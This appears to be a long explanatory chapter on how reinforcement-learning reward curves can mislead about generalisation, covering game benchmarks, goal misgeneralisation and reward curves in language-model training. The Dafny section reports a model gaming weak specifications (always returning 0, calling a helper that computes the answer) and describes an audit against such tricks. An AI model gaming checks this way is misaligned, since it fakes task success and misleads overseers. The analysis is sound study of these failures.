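The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them, almost all different, and its training score matches its test score, as the equation predicts. An agent that played the same number of episodes on 500 levels would have played each level about 4,000 times. The training scores hardly vary from row to row, and the agent with the highest one did worst on unseen levels.

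Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues accept the training curve on unlimited levels as a reasonable proxy for generalisation, but they prefer a fixed training set because well-chosen settings may speed up learning on unlimited levels without helping the agent generalise from a limited number. In their results, for example, the larger network solved 98.3% of the test levels and the smaller one 90.0% after training on unlimited levels. With 100 training levels, the two were nearly equal, at 66.6% and 66.8%. A curve on unlimited levels shows how good the policy is on that distribution, not how well the method generalises from a few levels.

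### How many levels are enough

Training return can also rank agents in the wrong order for generalisation. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several scattered coins to find, agents trained on 100 levels averaged a return of 14.0 in training and 2.2 on unseen levels, while agents trained on 1,600 levels averaged 10.4 and 8.9. With unlimited levels, training and test return both reached about 16. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels, some easy and some hard, works as a natural curriculum, so beyond a certain size even the training return rises with the number of levels.

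In an experiment with small mazes, the training return gave no information about performance on unseen levels. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018), agents looked for objects with positive rewards and avoided those with negative ones. The best possible return in every maze was 2.1. A separate process tested the current network on held-out mazes throughout training, so every agent had a training curve and a test curve. The table gives the final averages of the top three agents in each setting for two kinds of network.

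| Training mazes | Training return, both networks | Test return, convolutional | Test return, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

All eight training curves end at the maximum, while the test returns range from below zero to the maximum. Test returns also differ between the columns, although the agents trained on the same number of mazes and reached the same training return. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so it tends to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, which suits these mazes. A fully connected network has to learn how to treat the object separately for each position.

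The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise depends heavily on the task. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that closing the gap between performance on training levels and new ones took as many as 10,000. In the CoinRun study's randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 mazes still solved only 87.5% of new ones, compared with 99.2% of the training mazes. Simple control tasks need far less variety. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that about ten starting states were enough for the two-link arm of Acrobot, and five for a robot arm that throws a ball into a box. When they placed five boxes at random and specified which one to aim for, even 100 starting states left a gap.

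In the five-box task with a single starting state, the held-out return rose slightly at first and then fell as the agent overfitted to that state. The held-out return followed the same pattern for a few agents with small training sets in the maze study. Anyone who used only the training curve to decide when to stop would have trained these agents past their peak held-out return.

A change to an agent can affect training and held-out performance in opposite ways, so a result from training may not carry over. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) added a memory unit to agents for three Procgen games. The memory helped agents trained to explore as widely as possible. With memory, agents trained to maximise reward on 200 levels did worse in *Maze* and *Jumper*, which the paper attributes to overfitting, and about the same in *Miner*.

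Most Atari games always begin in the same way and present their challenges in the same order. To test the effect of a fixed order, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels. Each agent began with the first level, moved on when it completed a level, and started again from the first if it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training curves gave what the researchers call "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

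An unlimited supply of levels removes this problem only for the generator that produces them. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that generated levels can overcome overfitting to particular levels in arcade games, but that agents can then overfit to the distribution of generated levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues report that those agents' performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on the generator. Progressive validation would not detect this overfitting, since its equation refers to the training distribution.

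### Whether fast learning requires generalisation

A more ambitious argument relies on how early the curve rises. A video game has far more states than an agent can visit. If the agent plays well after visiting only a small share of them, it must be applying what it learned in some states to others. On this view, a more sample-efficient agent must generalise more.

Inferring generalisation from a rising curve assumes that a high return requires the agent to handle most of the states, which isn't true in a game without randomness. The original version of the Arcade Learning Environment was fully deterministic. Each game always started in the same state, and the same actions always had the same result. An agent could therefore get a high return by repeating one good sequence of actions and ignoring all other states.

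Several of Machado's co-authors built the Brute, an algorithm that exploits environments in which nothing is random. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and observations it has tried, with the rewards it received. A single try is enough to establish what an action leads to. The Brute replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. It treats each history as a separate state and never transfers anything from one to another, so it does not generalise.

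Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games. They then repeated the experiment with a form of randomness called sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | DQN, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 3,501 | 308 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 4,687 | 428 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
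| *Seaquest* | 621 | 1,397 | 81 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 673 | 148 | 687 |

A higher score from the same amount of play does not necessarily show better generalisation. In *Asterix*, the Brute scored almost twice as much as DQN on this basis, but with sticky actions it scored 308, not far above the usual reference score of 210 for random play.

With sticky actions, the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats the action it executed last:

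Aₜ = the agent's choice, with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = the previous action, with probability ς

The usual value of ς is 0.25. A new action then takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time (0.25 × 0.75) and two frames late 5% of the time. An agent that reacts to the screen can correct for such small delays, but they make a memorised sequence fail, because the chance that 20 changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

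Other ways of adding randomness are less effective than sticky actions. Many researchers had begun each test episode with a random number of idle frames, but the game was as deterministic as before after that, and Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still do well. In *Freeway* the idle frames have no effect. Delaying every action by a random time would stop the Brute, but it also makes some games harder. In *Q\*bert*, for example, jumping off the pyramid loses a life, and a random delay would prevent an agent from cancelling a bad jump in time, as it can with sticky actions.

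The Brute is a counterexample to the rule that learning from little data requires generalisation, but it scored lower than DQN in three of the five games. In *Beam Rider*, DQN scored four times as much. Sticky actions hardly changed DQN's scores in any game. These results are fair evidence that DQN responds to what is on the screen and can handle small deviations from its usual path, which supports the claim that it generalises to new situations in the same task.

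A rising training curve does not show that an agent will do well on unseen levels. To measure how much their agents could memorise, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues changed the training mazes so that each object's reward was as likely to be negative as positive. The signs were fixed for each maze but followed no pattern, so nothing an agent learned could help it in a new maze. With 1,000 such mazes, the convolutional agents still earned 2.0 of a possible 2.1 in training, but −0.1 in the test. Even with 10,000 mazes, they earned 1.2 in training.

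Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues then added sticky actions and random starting positions when evaluating the agents on the mazes they were trained on. Agents that had memorised the mazes kept their high scores. A repeated action moves an agent to a neighbouring square, where it has usually learned what to do as well. Sticky actions can expose an agent that ignores the screen, but they can't show whether an agent that uses the screen has learned the game or only a thousand particular mazes. The researchers therefore recommend separate training and test levels even for games that are already random.

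Randomness during training can narrow the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. In CoinRun with 500 training levels, agents whose actions were sometimes replaced by random ones did better on unseen levels. This helped more than weight penalties, dropout, batch normalisation or altered images, four standard remedies for overfitting. In the mazes, random starting positions during training also helped a little, but the agents could still fit mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. Evaluating agents on the training levels won't measure the gap that remains.

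### Simplified Atari games

An agent may handle every unseen level from a generator and still fail when the task itself changes. Tests on harder versions of a task are difficult to interpret because people also do worse on them. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore tested agents mainly on easier versions. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game is running and can recolour, freeze or remove objects.

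Nearly all the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, with sticky actions. Without further training, the researchers tested them on about 30 variations of 17 games. For four of the variations, the table shows average scores on the original game and on the variation. IMPALA is an algorithm that collects experience on many machines at once.

| Variation | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
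|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Pong*, opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Kangaroo*, no dangerous monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In *Pong* the cause is fairly clear. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can tell the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. An earlier study had shown that agents learn to do this. The shortcut doesn't lower the agent's score in the original game, so no reward curve from that game could reveal it.

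To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online (another passage of the paper gives 134). Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then a variation for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the games, and much higher in 11. They scored slightly lower in *Bank Heist*, where the variation adds police cars that never stop chasing the player, and clearly lower in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it adds a new maze. The agents' scores fell on most of these variations.

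The human results show that the variations are playable and mostly easier, but the comparison with the agents is less even than it looks. The participants were beginners with plenty of room to improve, whereas DQN's 19 points in *Pong* are close to the maximum of 21. People could also learn during their 15 minutes of play, while the agents' networks were frozen. The experiment did not test how far the same agents would recover with a few minutes of practice. Even so, an agent that can cross a road full of moving cars but fails when the cars have stopped has still generalised poorly.

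The size of the drop depends heavily on the agent. IMPALA's average over the variations stayed above the expert human reference, even though it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games from the human study. Blüml and colleagues suggest that how IMPALA collects data and its smoother updates may help. Its network may also matter, but the paper is unclear about which network PPO used for comparison. PPO has the small standard network in the main text and a network of IMPALA's type in the appendix.

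Agents that receive a description of the objects instead of the raw image also held up better. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on the objects' properties and relations, lost about 20% overall, the smallest drop of all. The benefit depends on the kind of change, and removing colour from the input protects an agent against little besides changes of colour. In *Boxing*, an ordinary PPO agent fell from 99 points to −1 when its boxer turned red, while a PPO agent that saw only a mask of the objects' positions scored 96 both times. But when the two boxers swapped sides, the ordinary agent still scored 57 and the one with the mask dropped to −65. The agents with masks had trained for only 40 million frames.

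The results for *Freeway* are a reason not to treat one altered version of a game as a test of a general ability to adapt. When the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, out of the way, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39 and IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11. When the cars stopped on the road, IMPALA's score rose and PPO's fell sharply.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

An agent may fail in a new situation because it doesn't know what to do, or because it skilfully pursues something its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines the second kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, as one in which the agent earns little reward in the new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward.

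"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" takes its main example from CoinRun, where the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers trained PPO agents on the usual levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had always earned the same reward, so the reward curve would have looked the same whichever one the agents had learned. Testing on unseen levels from the same generator, as the CoinRun study did, would not have revealed the difference either, because the coin is at the end of those levels too.

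Further experiments varied the kind of confusion:

- An agent trained in mazes with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.
- An agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

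In Swimmer, the reward was at fault, so the flailing figure earned a high return for behaviour that nobody wanted. In CoinRun the reward is correct, but the agent earns little of it once the coin is placed elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a nearly perfect training return is compatible with the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels can tell the two goals apart. On all other levels, any policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. Such a policy can lose return only on the share α, and at most 1 on each of those levels, so

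training shortfall ≤ α

If after training a share β of the levels tells the goals apart, and pursuing the wrong goal can cost more than C on each of them, there is a policy with

shortfall after training > β · C

With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, a policy can be within 0.01 of the best possible training return and still lose more than 0.72 once it is in use. The shortfall in training is too small to see on a reward curve. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.03, three times that shortfall.

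The theorem shows that training may produce such a policy, not that it will. In practice, even a little variety in the training levels can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often. But the kind of variety matters. In the maze task, where the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large. Procgen's random layouts made agents cope with new obstacles but did not separate the coin from the end of the level.

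Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for the informative levels during training. An adversary picks the levels on which the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best possible return. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves it away from the corner. They prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any distribution of the levels considered. The guarantee requires that the adversary can generate the informative levels and that the reward is correct on them. In their grid-world experiments, methods of this type were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but the agents still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

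### Tasks the algorithm was not tuned for

Papers that introduce an algorithm often use reward curves as evidence that it will work on other tasks. The sample size for that claim is the number of tasks tested. A hundred runs on one game provide a lot of evidence about the algorithm's performance on that game, but they count as one observation about its performance across games.

Researchers who adjust settings until the curves look good on a set of games have in a sense trained on those games, even if every agent starts from scratch. Bellemare and colleagues therefore divided the Atari games into training games, on which they chose their settings, and test games, which they used only after the settings were final. The five games in the comparison with the Brute are the training games. Machado and colleagues recommend the same split but found that some later researchers chose their settings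 on the full set of games and some tuned them separately for each game. Curves produced this way show how well the algorithm can do when tuned on the task at hand, which may be all that a user with one task needs to know.

The idea of testing on separate environments is older than deep reinforcement learning. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues credit it to Whiteson and colleagues, who in 2011 proposed evaluating agents on multiple environments to separate training from testing. But few tasks are available. The standard Atari set has only 60 games, and hundreds of papers have used them. A researcher who has never run an algorithm on the test games will still have read which methods do well on them, and may have built on those methods.

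Moving an algorithm to another benchmark is a stronger test, and Cobbe and colleagues did this in both directions between Procgen and Atari. Their version of PPO, tuned on Procgen, got competitive results on Atari. Rainbow, with its default Atari settings, struggled to learn anything beyond trivial behaviour on Procgen. It improved greatly when they spread training across eight parallel workers and averaged the workers' gradients, and it then beat PPO in several games, but it remained much less consistent across the 16. Rainbow's Atari curves did not show this problem, even though Procgen's designers modelled the benchmark on Atari.

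## Reward curves in the training of language models

A language model's episode is usually a single answer to a prompt, checked by a program, but in some tasks it is a chain of tool calls. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent up to 20 turns to check a program, read the error messages and revise the program before submitting it.

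The usual training algorithm is GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

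### What a training step contains

The horizontal axis usually counts optimiser steps. In each step the model answers a batch of prompts and the optimiser updates the weights, but batch sizes vary widely. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, lists 16 prompts per step but also reports that 1,000 steps cover 58% of a set of 1,718 problems, which works out at one problem per step. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) normally used 48 prompts per step, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 512. All three had the model write 16 answers per prompt.

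| Experiment | Prompts per step | Answers per step | Answers per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 16 | 16,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues | 48 | 768 | 768,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 512 | 8,192 | 8.2 million |

Cheng and colleagues initially trained for 200 steps, a fifth as many as Chen and colleagues, but their models wrote about a hundred times as many answers. Their training also included four weight updates per step, because they split each step's 512 prompts into batches of 128.

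A reward curve plotted against the number of prompts doesn't show how many answers the model gave per prompt or how often prompts were repeated. Khatri and colleagues kept the total number of answers per step fixed and varied the answers per prompt from 8 to 32, which hardly changed their reward curves when plotted against computing time. Plotted against prompts, the run with 32 answers would seem to need only a quarter as much data as the run with 8. Their training set has about 52,000 prompts, so one pass takes about 1,100 steps, and long runs make many passes. The training curve is a form of progressive validation only during the first pass, because after that the model is answering prompts it has already trained on.

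The number of tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, is a closer measure of the work done. But the same count can come from many short answers or a few long ones, and answers often grow longer during training. Cheng and colleagues report that each step took more GPU-hours as answers lengthened.

GPU-hours depend on the hardware and on how fully the software uses it. Khatri and colleagues used 80 GPUs for a typical run, 64 to generate answers and 16 to update the weights. When they changed the schedule so that the GPUs spent less time idle, the curve rose sooner but levelled off at a similar height. An advantage on this axis can therefore come from better scheduling. The axis also leaves out the compute spent searching for good settings. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, but the whole study took more than 400,000.

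The height of a reward curve also depends on how answers are scored and which prompts are included. Khatri and colleagues reward a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with −1, so a pass rate of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.2. They also drop a prompt from later passes through the data once the model answers it correctly at least 90% of the time. Suppose the pass rate is 0.95 on half of the prompts and 0.35 on the other half. Dropping the easy half lowers the average training pass rate from 0.65 to 0.35, even though the model has not changed.

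### Comparing runs by their training reward

Chen and colleagues studied which problems are best for training. They identified 46 attention heads, small components of the network, that seemed especially important for mathematical reasoning, and ranked 17,186 problems by how strongly each one activated them. They then trained models on different tenths of the ranking and on several comparison sets, with three or five runs per set. The table gives the training reward at step 1,000 and the percentage accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), undergraduate science (Minerva) and a hard competition (AIME 2024).

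| Training problems | Training reward | GSM8K | Minerva | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected olympiad problems (LIMR) | 0.775 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 15.4 |
| Middle tenth | 0.485 | 83.5 | 20.9 | 17.1 |
| Random tenth | 0.470 | 83.8 | 19.6 | 16.5 |
| Tenth with the strongest activation | 0.362 | 84.3 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| Top tenth, ranked with random heads | 0.296 | 85.7 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Tenth with the weakest activation | 0.265 | 85.8 | 22.5 | 14.9 |
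| All problems | 0.200 | 83.7 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| No training | – | 81.2 | 16.2 | 11.5 |

The correlation between training reward and test accuracy was −0.18 across runs and 0.03 across the averages of the seven training sets. The full dataset had the lowest reward, and it did worst on Minerva and best on AIME. The tenth of the data with the weakest activation had the second-lowest reward and did best on GSM8K and Minerva. Chen and colleagues mean this tenth when they conclude that the set with the lowest reward generalised best.

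Its lead is also uncertain. On GSM8K it beat the random tenth by 2.0 points, but its five runs had a standard deviation of 2.5, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points. With only seven averages, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8.

More fundamentally, each model earned its reward on different problems, and a model that trains on easier problems gets a higher reward without being any better. The experiment is good evidence against choosing a training set by its final reward, but it doesn't show that reward and accuracy diverge during a run. All seven sets produced models that beat the untrained one on these three tests.

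Chen and colleagues cite two findings from 2025 which also show that the reward curve and test accuracy can measure different things. Models improved even with spurious rewards, when the curve doesn't measure correctness. Training on a single example gave most of the usual gain, although the curve then covers only one problem.

### When training and held-out curves separate

A comparison within a single run avoids the problem of unequal training sets. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks mathematically whether a program meets its specification. A program that passed the verifier earned the full reward, and one that only compiled earned part of it. Tan recorded the reward on training and held-out tasks, first with the original tasks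 and then with a filtered set.

| Tasks | Checkpoint | Training reward | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | before training | – | 0.022 |
| Original | step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Original | step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |
| Filtered | before training | – | 0.003 |
| Filtered | step 120 | 0.197 | 0.247 |
| Filtered | step 150 | 0.090 | 0.097 |

In the last 70 steps on the original tasks, the training reward rose by 0.157 while the held-out reward fell by 0.042. Some of the fall may be noise, because it is measured from step 430, the checkpoint with the highest held-out score. Still, someone who saw only the training curve would have taken these steps for clear progress.

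Even the earlier rise in held-out reward was misleading. Tan looked at the model's answers to five held-out tasks and found that many exploited weak specifications. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. The held-out tasks came from the same source as the training tasks and had the same faults, so the same tricks raised the held-out reward.

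Tan then used another language model to rate the specifications and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. On the filtered tasks, the training and held-out rewards collapsed at the same time, so this time the problem was visible in the training curve.

A third run gave a model with 30 billion parameters up to four attempts at each task and showed it the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after it. Tan's abstract describes an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is the final reward of the smaller single-attempt model after its collapse. In the third run, success earns a reward of 1 on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, 0.56 on the third and 0.42 on the fourth, so the reward curve can rise because the model solves the same tasks in fewer attempts.

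### When held-out accuracy rises too

Ma and colleagues also trained models on Dafny programs, but guarded against such tricks with an automatic audit. It compares the submitted specification with the original and checks for statements that make the verifier assume what the program should prove. A submission that fails the audit scores less than an honest partial proof. For honest attempts, the reward depends on how many of the required proof steps succeed, so failed attempts can differ in reward.

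The share of held-out programs that a 35-billion-parameter model wrote and proved correct rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on a set of Rust programs, although neither Rust nor its verifier had appeared in training. These results are much stronger evidence of generalisation than a training curve. But the audit can't repair a specification that was weak from the start, so it would not have caught the program that always returned 0.

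In a harder task, the agent had to fix real bugs in Python projects and prove that a simplified model of each fix was correct. The share of bugs it fixed rose from 52.7% to 82.4% on the training tasks and from 59.6% to 72.5% on held-out tasks. The held-out gain was less than half as large, so the training curve correctly showed an improvement but overstated its size.

These held-out figures come from the best checkpoint, so they tend to overstate progress. For example, when Ma and colleagues removed a helper model that completes unfinished proofs in the same experiment, the best held-out score was still 6.4 points above the starting score, although the curve had no detectable upward trend (p = 0.67).

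Gains in the subject a model is trained on don't predict how its results will change in other subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved on mathematics tests. On a test of using software tools, Qwen3 fell from 30.9% to 22.7% while Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. On a science test, Qwen3 rose from 42.2% to 46.4% while Gemma fell from 36.7% to 32.5%. In one of the tool tasks, Qwen3 made the correct request both before and after training, but after training it also invented further exchanges and repeated the request, so it failed the task.

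### One attempt or many

The usual reward curve shows how often a single answer is correct. Pass@N is the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If p is the probability that one answer to a given problem is correct, then

Pass@N = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Training can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@N. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but Pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

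Researchers have disagreed about whether this happens in practice. Cheng and colleagues describe one 2025 study in which training improved results when the model had few attempts but worsened them when it had many, and another in which longer training increased the range of problems a model could solve. Their own results are mixed. The table gives percentages before and after training on mathematics. BoxNet is a planning puzzle about moving boxes.

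| Model and test | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen3, BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

The AIME changes are fragile because each test has only 30 questions. Qwen3's score on AIME 2024 fell because of two questions that the trained model never answered correctly in 1,024 attempts. The original model had answered one of them correctly three times and the other once. Even with no successes in 1,024 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.29%. Lucky guesses are also a problem on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Random guessing would find the right option for 99% of the questions within 16 attempts, so the original Qwen3's Pass@1024 of 100% is weak evidence of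 knowledge.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the models used in 16 answers per model to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of different methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that the original model had not used for that question. These methods were not necessarily new to the model, because a method that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time.

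### ScaleRL and its fitted curve

Khatri and colleagues tried to predict the result of a long training run from its early part. They combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and fitted this curve to the pass rate on held-out prompts:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation used so far, in GPU-hours. R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

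For the longest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The last column below uses an illustrative starting pass rate of 0.25.

| GPU-hours | Share of total gain | Pass rate if R₀ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 0.333 |
| 10,909 | 50% | 0.448 |
| 25,000 | 80% | 0.567 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 0.617 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 0.636 |
| 200,000 | 99% | 0.642 |

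Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the earliest 1,500, and then continued the run to 100,000. The new measurements followed the prediction closely, but this was an easier test than the doubling of computation suggests, because the model had already made 93% of the predicted gain by 50,000 hours. Whatever the starting pass rate, the curve predicts a further rise of at most about 3 points, so a forecast of no further change would also have been nearly right. For comparison, the ceilings from separate runs differ by up to about 2 points.

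Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rates on 1,000 prompts that they picked at random from the training dataset, Polaris-53K, and kept out of training. Every 100 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Because the model never practised on these prompts, the curve measures generalisation to new problems of the same kind. Khatri and colleagues say that performance on other tests is a separate question, which they don't fully address. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose during the long run, but in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while the pass rate on the 1,000 prompts kept rising.

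The fitted curves can also show when a slow start is worth accepting. Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but increased C_mid from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. If both runs start at 0.25, then at 10,000 GPU-hours the curves give 0.59 for the standard length and 0.43 for the longer one, and they cross at roughly 37,000 GPU-hours. As with agents A and B, a comparison at a small budget would favour the method that ends lower.

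### How firmly the data fix the ceiling

The estimated ceiling depends partly on the formula. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, R = A − D / Cᴮ, to the same run. They got a ceiling of 1.0 when they fitted it from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when they started at 5,000. They prefer the S-shaped curve because it gave 0.645 from both starting points and predicted the later measurements. However, their procedure for fitting it searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80.

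Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one that has no ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C / C_ref)

If the pass rate rises in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. This can't continue indefinitely, since a pass rate can't exceed 1. But the middle of an S-shaped curve is also almost straight on a logarithmic axis, so measurements from that part can't show which of the two the pass rate follows.

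They fitted both curves to two Qwen3 runs up to step 200. One run used mathematics problems and the other added programming problems. The table gives R² (the share of the variation that a curve explains) and the ceiling of the S-shaped curve with two different horizontal axes. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Training and test | R², S-shaped | R², no ceiling | Ceiling, GPU-hour axis | Ceiling, step axis |
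|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH500 | 0.982 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.361 | 0.379 |
| Both, AIME 2024 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.466 | 0.458 |
| Both, LiveCodeBench | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.485 | 0.380 |

The two curves fit about equally well. The R² values in the table are for the GPU-hour axis. In the last row, switching the axis from GPU-hours to steps lowers the estimated ceiling from 48.5% to 38.0%, even though the model and test scores are the same.

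Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve with no ceiling. The mixed run levelled off, and the S-shaped curve predicted most of its later scores better. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the fitted ceilings do not show how well the models could eventually perform.

This criticism applies most strongly to runs that stop before the curve bends. Khatri and colleagues' longest run went well past its bend, so there is better evidence for its ceiling. That ceiling is still specific to one recipe, model and dataset. In an earlier version of their recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

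Few researchers can repeat runs of this size. Khatri and colleagues trained three ScaleRL models at a smaller scale and found that the ceiling varied by up to 0.015 either way. They treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. Three runs are too few to estimate the variation well, and results from other recipes may vary more.

### A guarantee for unseen prompts

Learning theory offers another way to connect training reward with performance on new prompts. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

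true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √((K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of training prompts and n is the number of answers used to measure accuracy on each. K is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model. Memorising many separate answers would make this description long, so a small K limits how much the model can have memorised.

Zhu and colleagues' mathematics dataset has 456,285 prompts, and they measured accuracy with 64 answers per prompt. If the change takes 6,000 bits (an illustrative figure) and δ is 0.05, the formula subtracts 7.6 points from the training accuracy. They measured training accuracy on a sample of 4,096 prompts, which subtracts another 2.2 points.

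Ordinary training changes a model far too much for this to work. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a model in the usual way, then taught a second copy of the original 4-billion-parameter model to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers. The second model's changes were on average 14,796 times as compressible as the first's. If the formula were applied to changes that took that many times more bits to store, it would subtract over 900 points and guarantee nothing.

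The compressed models kept 84–97% of the ordinary models' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the compressed models' guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's measured accuracy, so the improvement wasn't only memorisation. The guarantee covers only the compressed models.

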